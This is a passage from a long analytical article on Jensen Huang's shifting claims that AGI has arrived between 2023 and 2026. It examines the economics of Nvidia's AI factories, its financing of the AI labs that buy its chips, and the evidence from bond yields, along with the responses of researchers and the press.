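Huang's next statement about AGI came on 26 August 2026, on a call with financial analysts about Nvidia's results. The official transcript, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), shows that Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, raised the subject. He asked how recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, and AGI would affect demand for Nvidia's products. Reitzes said OpenAI thought it could reach AGI by the end of the year. PCWPlus' *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI*, a Hungarian report, describes OpenAI's expectation more narrowly, as an internal system that Altman would call AGI.

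Reitzes asked about the future, and Huang first answered in the future tense. He said demand was "going to inflect further" and that Nvidia, which had roughly 40,000 employees, would one day have 400,000 agents, or 4 million, working in the background day and night.

Then he said that agents were in a sense already improving themselves, because after each job an agent assesses how it could do better next time and updates its "skill file", a written set of instructions. He called this a "coarse-grained self-improvement" and immediately added that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". In the next sentence he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He said the important thing for the industry was that AI was doing useful work and generating profitable tokens, and that more computing power would generate more of them.

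Skill files are weak evidence of AGI. If a claw notes that one flour mill delivers only on Tuesdays, it will order flour more sensibly next month, but the language model that reads the note is no more capable than before. A new employee who keeps a good notebook improves in the same way. That's valuable, but people who worry or get excited about recursive self-improvement usually have in mind an AI that designs a better AI.

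"For many tasks" is also an odd qualifier for general intelligence, because it limits a claim of generality. Still, this may be Huang's most accurate statement about AGI. Apart from the label, he is claiming that AI does as well as people at many tasks, which OpenAI's GDPval results had already supported in March.

### "AGI has arrived"

Eleven days later, Huang dropped the qualification. According to Hector (2026), in *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in between, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman greeted the launch by saying "welcome to the AGI era".

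Announcing an era is conveniently vague, because an era can begin gradually and nobody has to name the test that the model passed. The phrase fits OpenAI's recent view of AGI as gradual, and since the April deal with Microsoft, no payments depended on such an announcement.

Huang made his own declaration in a short post on X on Sunday 6 September. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) quotes it in full. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+" of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, then wrote "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years" and "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI and added that 400,000 more chips would come online next.

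Roytburg reports that Huang deleted an earlier version of the post, which gave the number of chips as 300,000. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) gives the corrected figure of more than 100,000. The mistake does not affect the claim about AGI, because the number of chips indicates how much computing power OpenAI had for training, not what Astra can do. But it suggests that Huang wrote the post quickly, which is a reason not to read too much into its exact wording.

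Huang's post didn't define AGI or mention a billion-dollar company. He also didn't say "I think", as he had in March, or "for many tasks". The post is so short that the missing caveats aren't strong evidence that he changed his mind, but all his earlier statements had been either conditional or offhand, and this one was neither.

He also named a particular model, Astra, for the first time. In March his example had been an agent on OpenClaw, which can run on many companies' models. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Astra had near-perfect scores on several tests but was behind Claude in other areas. If Astra is AGI, it's hard to see why a rival that is better at some things and worse at others wouldn't be.

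The mood at OpenAI was less celebratory than Brockman's words suggest. On the day of Huang's post, the company's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The two reactions are compatible, since someone can want to slow down because they believe a system is very capable.

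### Superintelligence, in places

Huang went further on 14 September, at a conference run by the All-In podcast. A host asked whether AI had reached AGI, if AGI means human-level intelligence, and then asked about superintelligence. Huang replied that we had reached AGI and that AI was already superintelligent in some specific fields. *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论* (杨, 2026) is an edited transcript in Chinese, so it is a guide to his meaning rather than his exact words.

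His first example was driving. He argued that a car that drives better than a human is superintelligent at driving, and that self-driving systems could already have a tenth as many accidents as people do. He said the same of some tasks in biology, such as designing proteins and screening possible drugs by computer.

Under this definition, superintelligence is decades old. Deep Blue was superintelligent at chess when it beat the world champion in 1997, and a pocket calculator is superintelligent at long division. Using the word this way is fine as long as listeners know. But Huang's accident figure, even if it is right, compares the car with human drivers as a whole, not with the best of them. What most people call superintelligence seems closer to his "God AI", which he had put on a galactic timescale in January.

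Huang gave his clearest answer about AGI itself in this exchange. The host defined AGI as human-level intelligence, which is close to the loose common definition, and Huang said yes to it without bringing up short-lived apps or particular tasks. His answer is evidence against the view that he meant only something narrow in March, although he was talking about much newer AI this time.

### What moved and what stayed the same

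| Occasion | What would count as AGI | When | AI named | Huang's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DealBook Summit, November 2023 | Passing many tests about as well as a normal human | Within five years | None | "fairly competitive to a normal human" |
| Stanford, March 2024 | Doing well on every test people can think of | In five years | None | "every single one" |
| London panel, November 2025 | Enough general intelligence to be useful | Now | None | "we're already there" |
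| Fridman interview, March 2026 | A company worth over $1 billion, however briefly | Now | Agents on OpenClaw | "I think we've achieved AGI" |
| Earnings call, August 2026 | Not stated | Now, "for many tasks" | Agents in general | "already achieved AGI" |
| Post on X, September 2026 | Not stated | Now | GPT-6 Astra | "AGI has arrived" |
| All-In conference, September 2026 | Human-level intelligence | Now | None | Yes (in Chinese translation) |

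The biggest change is in the date Huang gives for AGI. In March 2024 he still put it five years away, and 20 months later he said it was already here. He had a respectable reason to bring the date forward, because AI had gained the ability to reason, which he said it lacked in 2023. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024, less than a year after he said "We can't reason yet". He put o1 between ChatGPT and Astra in his post on X, and on No Priors he discussed the rapid improvement in reasoning as one of the surprises of 2025.

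But he didn't say that AI had passed his tests, and he didn't mention them in the later statements. He replaced exams with usefulness, then with a company's value, and then stated no measure. So it's impossible to tell how much of the change in date came from better AI and how much from an easier standard.

The later declarations are also hard to reconcile. If we were "already there" in November 2025, AGI can't also have arrived the following September. Either Huang was using a higher, unstated standard by then, or he uses the word for any impressive advance in AI. His remark in August that the milestones are senseless makes the second explanation more likely, since someone who believes that won't be very careful about when he says one has been reached.

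Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* gives a harsher explanation, that Huang has no consistent theory of intelligence and defines AGI in whatever way makes "yes, we're there" the easiest answer. That is unfair to his first two statements, because he chose those definitions himself and under both the answer was "not yet". It is also incomplete for 2026, because Fridman and the All-In host each supplied the definition that he said yes to. The criticism is fairer when applied to how he treats other people's definitions. When Murgia asked about human-level intelligence, he answered about useful applications, and in March he took Fridman's test in its most lenient form.

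Huang has nearly always said that the answer depends on how AGI is defined, and he is right. He said so to Sorkin in 2023 and at Stanford in 2024, and "You decide" in London amounts to the same thing. But in 2023 and 2024 he also said which definition he was using, so people could check his forecast later, which they can't do with "You decide."

### Did the 2023 forecast come true?

At the All-In conference, Huang complained about other people's failed predictions, such as that radiologists would disappear. He said people should write forecasts down and look back in a few years to see who was right. His own forecast from DealBook is now three years old and has two years left.

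If "a whole bunch of tests" means written exams, Huang's forecast came true early. AI could already pass the bar exam by the time of the Stanford talk, so part of the forecast was nearly true when he made it. By 2026 the best models were competing with professionals at many kinds of office work, a higher standard than matching a normal human. Huang probably had this reading in mind, and under it he deserves credit, particularly since many people in 2023 would have called five years too optimistic.

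But he said the tests should reflect "basic intelligence", and AI did poorly on some of the most basic tasks. On the London panel where Huang said "we're already there", the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said even the most powerful language models failed "rudimentary spatial intelligence tests", which measure how well they understand objects and space. That was over a year ago, and newer models may do better.

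AI models could also struggle with simple computer chores. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg in September that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but only with him "babysitting it for three hours". A normal person who needed that much supervision would not seem very competent. This is a single example, and GPT-5.6 came before Astra, but a fair list would include this sort of task.

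The forecast Huang made at Stanford is much harder to meet, because a single failed test would make it wrong. Suppose the list has 200 tests and an AI has a 98% chance of doing well on each, independently of the others. It would do well on 196 of them on average, enough to be called competitive with a normal human, but its chance of doing well on all 200 would be less than 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). Real results wouldn't be independent, so the chance would probably be somewhat higher, but "every single one" is still far more demanding than "a whole bunch".

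In the Stanford version, Huang imagined giving the list of tests to the computer industry first, which makes them easier to pass because companies would have five years to train their models for them. This isn't cheating, but a student who has seen the exam questions can get full marks without understanding much else. Similarly, an AI that passed every test on a published list might still fail at a task the list left out.

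By December 2026 AI had not met the Stanford standard. In METR's latest tests, for instance, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the current rate of progress, AI could well score highly on any fixed list of tests by the March 2029 deadline. But Huang never specified the list, so a critic in 2029 will still be able to add another test.

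## What are AI factories, and does Nvidia gain from the claim?

Half an hour before Fridman asked about AGI, Huang told him that he considered Nvidia's growth "inevitable" because AI has changed what a computer is for. This argument takes up much of the interview, and it shows how much Nvidia stands to gain if people believe agents can already run companies.

### From warehouses to factories

Huang said that for most of their history, computers have mainly stored and fetched files. For example, a newspaper writes a recipe for lentil soup once, and its computers send the same page to a million readers with very little work for each. A language model writes a new recipe for everyone who asks, perhaps leaving out the onions for a reader who has none. This takes far more processing because the model has to do a large calculation for every token.

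Huang compares the old kind of data centre to a warehouse and the new kind to a factory that turns electricity into tokens for sale. "Warehouses don't make much money," he told Fridman, whereas a factory's output directly generates revenue. But Google and Meta became two of the most profitable companies in the world largely by storing other people's pages and posts and showing adverts next to them. The factory comparison fits best where customers pay by the token, and less well where a chatbot is free to use. Huang expects tokens to come in grades, like iPhones, ranging from free to expensive.

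Huang used to picture Nvidia's product as a chip he could hold up on stage, but he now pictures a site that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and takes thousands of people to switch on. Nvidia earns more from each site as it supplies more of what goes inside. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put its potential revenue per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for the Hopper generation of chips, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for the new Vera Rubin, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

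### Four scaling laws and a loop

Huang believes the world will need many such factories because AI improves with computing power in four separate ways, which he calls scaling laws.

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, follows a law that researchers have measured: each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the model's prediction error by a roughly constant percentage, provided the model and its data grow too. Huang recalled the panic when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the data was running out. He thinks the industry has got round this with synthetic data, which AI produces by rewriting and extending human material.

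Huang also expects synthetic data to keep post-training, the later stage of training, growing. Many people told him that test-time scaling, which lets a finished model work longer on each question, would need only small, cheap chips. He thought that was illogical because "thinking is way harder than reading".

Huang's agentic scaling law is about increasing the number of agents. An agent can start other agents to help it, and he compared this to Nvidia, which grows much more easily by hiring people than by getting more work out of him.

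The four form a loop. Agents generate new data as they work, people or software select the best of it, and that data goes back into pre-training for the next model. Huang concluded that "intelligence is gonna scale by one thing, and that's compute".

The weak point of the loop is choosing which results to learn from. A computer can run a program that an agent writes and keep the version that works, but if an agent manages a café for six months, it's much harder to say which of its decisions were good. This would help explain why METR found faster progress on tasks with checkable answers. Huang also has less evidence for a law about agents than for the one about pre-training, since ten agents may do ten times the work or may get in one another's way. Under all four laws, the way to get better AI is to buy more of what Nvidia sells, so Huang has good reason to favor them, though that doesn't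 make them wrong.

### Why Nvidia designs the whole building

A large model no longer fits on one chip, so thousands of chips have to share the work and constantly exchange results. Huang explained the difficulty with Amdahl's law, a formula from the 1960s for how much faster a whole job gets when you speed up one part of it:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part now runs. Suppose calculation takes half the time (p = 0.5) and moving data between chips takes the other half. If the calculation becomes a million times faster, p/s is almost zero, but the speedup is only about 1/0.5, or 2, because moving the data takes as long as before. Even if calculation took 95% of the time, making it 100 times faster would make the whole job only about 17 times faster.

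Nvidia therefore has to design its processors, networking, memory, cooling, power supply and software together, which Huang calls "extreme co-design". One Vera Rubin rack has at least 1.3 million components from about 200 suppliers and weighs two or three tons. The racks are too dense to put together on site, so suppliers now assemble them before shipping.

Huang said he wanted to add 10,000 computers and go a million times faster. If the computers only divide up the old job, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 10,000 times at most. The rest of the speedup has to come from better chips and from changing the calculation itself, which is presumably why he includes algorithms in the design.

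Nvidia risks designing hardware for the wrong kind of AI. Huang said new model designs appear about every six months, while hardware takes about three years. He said the previous generation of racks was built to run large language models, and Vera Rubin was built for agents that use tools.

Amdahl's law also applies to his agents. If half of a company's work has to happen in sequence, such as waiting for a customer to try the product before changing it, even a million agents can at most double the company's speed.

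### What a factory could earn

An AI factory's yearly revenue is its power, times the tokens it makes per second from each watt, times the seconds in a year, times the share of capacity it sells, times the price per token. As an illustration with round numbers, a site that has 1 gigawatt for its computers, makes one token per second per watt, and sells 60% of its capacity would sell about 19 quadrillion tokens a year. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, its yearly revenue would be $18.9 billion.

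At Kress's figure, filling that gigawatt with Vera Rubin systems costs $40 billion, or $8 billion a year if they last five years. Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour adds about $0.6 billion a year. That leaves roughly $10 billion for the building, staff, interest, model training and any profit. If the price fell below about 46 cents per million tokens, revenue wouldn't cover the systems and electricity.

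Electricity is only about 3% of revenue in this example. Huang cares so much about tokens per watt because power is scarce. A site that can't get a second gigawatt can grow only by getting more from its first. Competition makes efficiency more urgent. Huang told Fridman that the cost of a token falls about tenfold a year, and Kress said Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much per megawatt as its predecessor, Grace Blackwell Ultra.

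| | Tokens per second per watt | Price per million tokens | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | $1.00 | $18.9 billion |
| Price falls tenfold, same chips | 1 | $0.10 | $1.9 billion |
| Price falls tenfold, chips 30 times better | 30 | $0.10 | $56.8 billion |

The owner in the middle row goes from a healthy business to a disastrous one without doing anything wrong. This gives owners a powerful reason to keep buying new chips, which benefits Nvidia. But it fits poorly with Kress's assurance that Nvidia's systems are "durable", since a five-year-old factory may still run perfectly and earn very little. The bottom row assumes that people will buy 30 times as many tokens.

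### Will anyone pay $1,000 per million tokens?

Huang said that customers willing to pay $1,000 per million tokens were "just around the corner", and added, "It's not if, it's only when." The prediction is fairly plausible, since OpenAI's 2025 list price for o1-pro, a model that generated long reasoning before its answers, was already $600 per million output tokens. At $1,000, a 1,000-word memo would cost about $1.33, plus the cost of the reasoning tokens. An answer that took 100,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $100, which many companies would pay for good legal or engineering advice.

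The forecast doesn't conflict with tenfold yearly price cuts either, because the cuts apply to tokens of a given quality and the $1,000 price is for the best tokens. But tokens at that price can only be a small part of the market. If the factory above sold all its output at that price, it would take in $18.9 trillion a year, more than half of US GDP. Huang gave no date, so his prediction can't be proven wrong.

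### Can Nvidia reach $3 trillion in revenue?

When Huang was asked to imagine Nvidia being worth $10 trillion, he said it could "of course" reach $3 trillion in revenue in the near future. He said he knew of no physical limit that would prevent it, and he recalled people telling him long ago that a chip designer without its own factories could never pass $1 billion.

Nvidia has since reported revenue of $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion for the first three quarters of its 2027 financial year, and forecast about $130 billion for the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That makes about $424 billion for the year ending in January 2027. In August, Kress expected growth of about 70% in the following year, which would bring revenue to about $720 billion. If revenue kept growing at 70% a year, it would pass $3 trillion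 in the year ending January 2031. If growth slowed to 30% a year after January 2028, revenue would pass $3 trillion in the year ending January 2034.

Huang's forecast is therefore possible, but customers would have to find the money. Kress expected the five largest cloud companies to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027, which has to cover buildings and other companies' equipment as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia alone would need more than twice that amount to reach $3 trillion a year. There are also physical limits, at least for now. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $3 trillion means 75 gigawatts of new systems every year, while the United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Some of those systems would replace old ones and need no new power, and revenue per gigawatt may keep rising. But Kress also told analysts that Nvidia couldn't meet demand, partly because memory chips were scarce,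 and that she expected shortages to last at least until early 2028.

### Using the grid's idle power

Huang's favourite answer to the shortage of power was to use the grid's spare capacity. Utilities build the grid to meet demand on the worst few days of summer and winter. The other 99% of the time, he said, it runs at perhaps 60% of its peak. He wants data centres to use the spare power, then draw less from the grid when hospitals and homes need it, by slowing down, moving work to another site or starting a backup generator.

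He sees three obstacles. Customers demand near-perfect service, often "six nines", or 99.9999% availability, which allows about 32 seconds of failure a year. He suspects their chief executives don't know their contract negotiators insist on this. Data centres also have to be able to slow down without losing data, and utilities have to sell cheaper, less reliable power alongside guaranteed power. A utility that needs five years to expand the grid might then supply a data centre the following month.

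If the factory above cut its power to 80% for 1% of the year (about 88 hours), as Huang suggested, it would lose about 0.2% of its yearly output, worth roughly $38 million. That is far less than the $18.9 billion in sales it would lose by waiting a year for a guaranteed connection.

A cut to 80% wouldn't be enough, though, because a new data centre would still add 0.8 gigawatts of demand when the grid had nothing to spare. To run entirely on idle power, it would have to cut its draw almost to zero at those times or use its own generators. Shutting down for all 88 hours would cost only about 1% of a year's sales, so the idea could still work. A bigger doubt is whether the spare power is in the right place, because a local line can be full while power stations elsewhere stand idle. Running those stations more would also burn more fuel.

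Nvidia's later deals haven't relied on idle power alone. By August it had secured land and power in Ohio for a campus whose first stage would supply 4.25 gigawatts of computing to OpenAI. As long as memory is a tighter bottleneck than power, freeing up grid capacity wouldn't by itself let Nvidia ship many more systems.

### What Nvidia gains from talk of AGI

If agents can already start and run companies, businesses that don't use them are falling behind, and each agent uses tokens all day. Investors would also have more reason to fund AI companies, and that money soon reaches the chipmakers. Kress said venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and roughly 70% of such funding goes to computing.

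Roytburg reported that after Huang declared AGI again in September, the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to do so. He plainly did, as one of Nvidia's largest shareholders. Eleven days earlier, Huang had said "Now, compute is revenue" in Nvidia's announcement of quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, and a net profit of $59.7 billion (NVIDIA, 2026).

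Nvidia's interest goes beyond selling chips, because it also helps its customers pay for them. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. It is using its own credit to help one unnamed lab secure nearly 2 gigawatts of computing, and it has agreed with six big investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up funds that would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. "We get paid twice," Kress said of Nvidia's deals with smaller cloud companies. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a site's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which reassures the banks, and takes a share of the revenue above that minimum.

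She acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing". Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. The cash returns to Nvidia as revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia has in effect paid $2.5 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. That is a good deal if the lab succeeds. But the $10 billion in revenue is poor evidence of demand from customers Nvidia hasn't funded, and if Nvidia could have sold the chips to someone else for cash, the shares cost it the full $10 billion.

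Kress replied that the labs' own customers are real and growing fast, that the labs simply can't borrow as cheaply as older companies, and that other customers could use the chips if a lab failed. The last point is convincing if one lab fails, but much less so if several fail at once because demand for AI has dropped. She expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year to come from labs that rely on its financial strength.

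These investments also mean that Nvidia can now report a higher profit when investors become more excited about AI, even if it sells no more chips. Its shareholdings and similar investments grew from about $35 billion to $94 billion in the first half of its financial year. Gains on shares contributed $23.7 billion, a sixth of its pre-tax profit for those six months, though not all of that came from AI labs.

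In November, news broke that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, cites Reuters as reporting that the exact subject was unknown and that an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The public information so far doesn't justify linking the investigation to customer financing, let alone to AGI.

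### Does the incentive make the claim false?

Huang's interest is a reason to give less weight to his word, but it doesn't count against AGI itself, because a person can profit from saying something true. Suppose he would declare AGI with 90% probability if it had arrived and with 60% probability if it hadn't. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI existed should then raise that to about 27% after hearing him. His statement would be weak evidence in favour, and the argument would have to rest on what agents can do.

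The incentive to sell chips also explains less than it seems to, because Huang had the same incentive in 2023 and 2024, when he said AGI was five years away. Saying AGI is close may even be a better sales pitch than saying it has arrived, since companies spend most freely when they think they are in a race that nobody has won yet.

His caveats in March are also hard to reconcile with a pure sales pitch. He chose an app that goes out of business as his example, and he volunteered that 100,000 agents had no chance of building Nvidia. The remark about the app is better evidence of sincerity, because it makes the product look less impressive and does nothing for Nvidia, whereas Huang loses nothing by telling shareholders that no AI could build a rival to the company.

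Huang most likely believes what he says, and the incentive probably affects his wording more than his opinion. He could have expressed the same opinion by saying "agents might get lucky with an app" instead of "we've achieved AGI", but that wouldn't have made headlines.

### What Nvidia's share price did

Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after the March interview and 2% on 8 September, the first day of trading after Huang's post about Astra. Roytburg concluded that investors either don't believe Huang or had already priced in AGI. The falls don't establish either explanation, because Nvidia's shares often move this much for no obvious reason.

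Other shares rose on that September day. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, gained 15%, and SoftBank, a big investor in OpenAI, gained 2%. Luria, the analyst who called the AI-built company hypothetical, thought investors were responding to Astra, which had put OpenAI back in the lead. He said traders tend to sell Nvidia, which is "too big to grow", to raise money for smaller companies like CoreWeave. His explanation fits the day's price moves fairly well, and it doesn't depend on what investors think about AGI.

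The August results show the risk of reading too much into such moves. Nvidia's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading during the call in which Huang said AI had achieved AGI "for many tasks". But Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia doubles quarterly revenue to $96 billion*, also reports that Nvidia had just forecast 70% growth for the following year, when analysts expected 44%. The forecast is a much likelier cause of the rise.

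### Why Halperin looks at interest rates

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that shares are "a giant pain in the butt" as a signal because they reflect so many things at once. AI could transform the economy while competition kept AI companies' profits low, as happened to Uber and Lyft. He prefers real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Investors can read them from the yields on inflation-protected US government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it and keeps it.

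His argument, which he developed with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, starts from why people save. If you expect to be much richer in ten years, you have less reason to put money aside now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If you fear that AI may kill everyone, you also have less reason to save. Both hopes and fears about powerful AI should therefore push real rates up. The simplest version is

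r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and ρ is impatience, including the yearly chance of not being alive to spend the money. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 10%, it is 11%. This matches Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates.

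High interest rates could make Nvidia's shares fall even if a real AGI increased the company's future profits. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $82 today at an interest rate of 2%, but only $39 at 10%.

Real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres. But they are still far below the level that 10% growth would imply, and Astra's release hardly moved them. For the next five years, Halperin forecasts something like the dot-com boom, but "twice as fast and twice as hard", and Roytburg thinks investors seem to expect much the same.

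### Bond yields around model releases

The most careful test of this idea is Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026, first released in 2025). They measured how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Halperin's argument implies that yields should rise if a new model makes investors expect faster growth.

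Bond yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. The average drop for some bonds was more than 0.1 percentage points, which is large for such a calm market. The fall usually began in the two or three weeks before the model's release, perhaps because outside testers already had it.

To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the measurement 5,000 times, each time drawing the same number of random dates from each year. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates produced a result as extreme as the real one only about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. Over 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. The evidence that the drop happened is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lasted.

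Halperin told Roytburg that the pattern "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed". But Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier, and did not change significantly around the 13 that moved it later. If investors were disappointed, yields should have fallen mainly around the releases that moved the date later, unless bond traders and Metaculus forecasters were disappointed by different things.

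A standard model (with γ = 2), taken literally, implies that each release cut expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, investors may have come to think an extreme outcome less likely, either human extinction or an economy so rich that money stops mattering.

Several other explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic. AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, while bondholders expect to lose income and save more as a precaution. Rich households may save much of what they gain from AI and put some of it into bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig question whether falling yields must mean lower growth expectations. They propose that growth from AI would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found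 little support for this, since the cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed around the releases.

The result also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around a typical open-weight release. With these models included, the total effect of AI releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

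Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. This is reasonable, but Björkegren's result makes it less certain, and the direction of the effect is still unexplained. They also found no clear pattern in Nvidia's share price around the same releases, which supports Halperin's view that share prices are a poor signal.

This kind of evidence can show what investors expect, but investors have no special knowledge of what an AI can do. The sample also ended three months before Huang spoke to Fridman. Bond yields could not show whether he was right about his app, because even $1.5 billion in revenue in a year would be about 0.005% of the US economy, far too little to move an interest rate.

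## How did researchers, executives and the press respond?

Investors paid little attention to Huang's March claim, but people on X noticed it on 23 March, the day the interview came out, and TechSpot embedded a post from that day. A week later, Kahn wrote that "AI boosters" on social media had "breathlessly amplified" the claim, and that Huang no doubt knew it would make headlines.

### What the headlines left out

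"We've achieved AGI" makes sense by itself, but Huang's caveats depend on Fridman's question. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" was therefore easy to cut from a headline or short clip.

The Verge and Tom's Guide both kept Huang's "I think" in their headlines. The Tom's Guide headline added that Huang "believes we've finally reached artificial general intelligence", but did not mention that he was answering a question about a billion-dollar company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East claimed in its headline that AGI was here and could run companies, though Huang had said only that running companies was "possible". By 24 March, gentic.news had replaced Huang's "we" with Nvidia.

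The articles were often better than their headlines. In *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, Buntz (2026) called Huang's definition "modest" and quoted both his remark about an app that dies away and his "zero percent" figure.

### "I don't think we have"

Like Kahn, the journalist Hamish Hector thought Fridman's test measured the wrong thing. He went further in TechRadar's *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*, where he wrote that even an AI that matched Nvidia's success wouldn't be AGI. In his view, an AGI has to apply what it knows to new situations as a person does, without separate training for each task.

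This is a good objection to the 50-cent app, since an agent could make one by recombining things it had seen many times. It is much less convincing about Nvidia, because an AI that built a company like that from nothing would have had to cope with three decades of new situations, and it's hard to see how it could do so without the ability Hector asks for.

Hector also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the association published the survey in March 2025, a year before the interview, and a researcher could doubt that scaling would produce AGI and still expect it soon by another route.

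Better-known researchers had raised more detailed objections before Huang spoke. Buntz, for example, contrasted Huang's claim with views that Gary Marcus expressed in an October 2025 talk. Marcus later commented on Huang in September 2026, when he asked about the financial incentive.

The most useful of these earlier objections is about memory and learning. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that AI was "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He wanted systems that learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that a month later, in New Delhi, he put continual learning first because most models stop learning once their training ends. He told Big Technology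 that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs of this kind.

After a year of running a company and dealing with 500 angry customers, a human manager would have become better at handling them without trying, but an AI agent would have only its notes. This is a serious problem for the part of Fridman's test that requires an AI to "grow, and run" a company. It matters much less for the app Huang described, which would be gone before there was much to learn.

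Yann LeCun went further at Davos and said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He argued that they can pass the bar exam because "language is easy", but the physical world is hard, which is why nobody has a domestic robot. He couldn't imagine building agents without a "world model" that lets them predict the effects of their actions. By March people were running many agents without the kind of world model he had in mind. These agents were useful but often failed to foresee problems, so he was probably right about the weakness and too pessimistic about what agents could do despite it.

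### The argument that AGI was already here

On 2 February, seven weeks before the interview, *Nature* published a comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, reached the same conclusion as Huang but argued for it far more carefully.

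The four start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system, one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They argue that we judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do, without examining their brains. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "the same applies to artificial systems".

Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. At the lowest level, a system can hold an ordinary conversation. Other researchers at UC San Diego had found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. At the expert level, a system wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about practical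 matters. At the highest level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues hold that the best language models had reached the expert level, and that requiring revolutionary discoveries would disqualify nearly every human.

Much of the comment deals with objections, usually by finding a person with the same shortcoming:

- Language models make things up, but people have false memories and state them confidently.
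- They have no body, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent.
- They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.
- They lack a model of the world, but having one only means being able to say what would happen if things were different. (LeCun would surely want more than that.)

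Hassabis's definition shows most clearly that the disagreement is about the standard for AGI. He said at Davos that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities humans have, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Chen thinks people who ask for so much are confusing AGI with superintelligence, because "no individual human can do that". Since Chen compares a model with one person and Hassabis compares it with the best of humanity, they could agree on everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

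The comment gives Huang less support than its title suggests. It treats profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of its definition, so on that view Fridman's test would be a poor measure of intelligence. It also concedes that language models don't form their own goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which it describes as answering only when asked. A system with that limitation could be very intelligent and still be unable to start a company.

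### Replies to the comment

The replies were about the comment and not about Huang, but several apply to him too.

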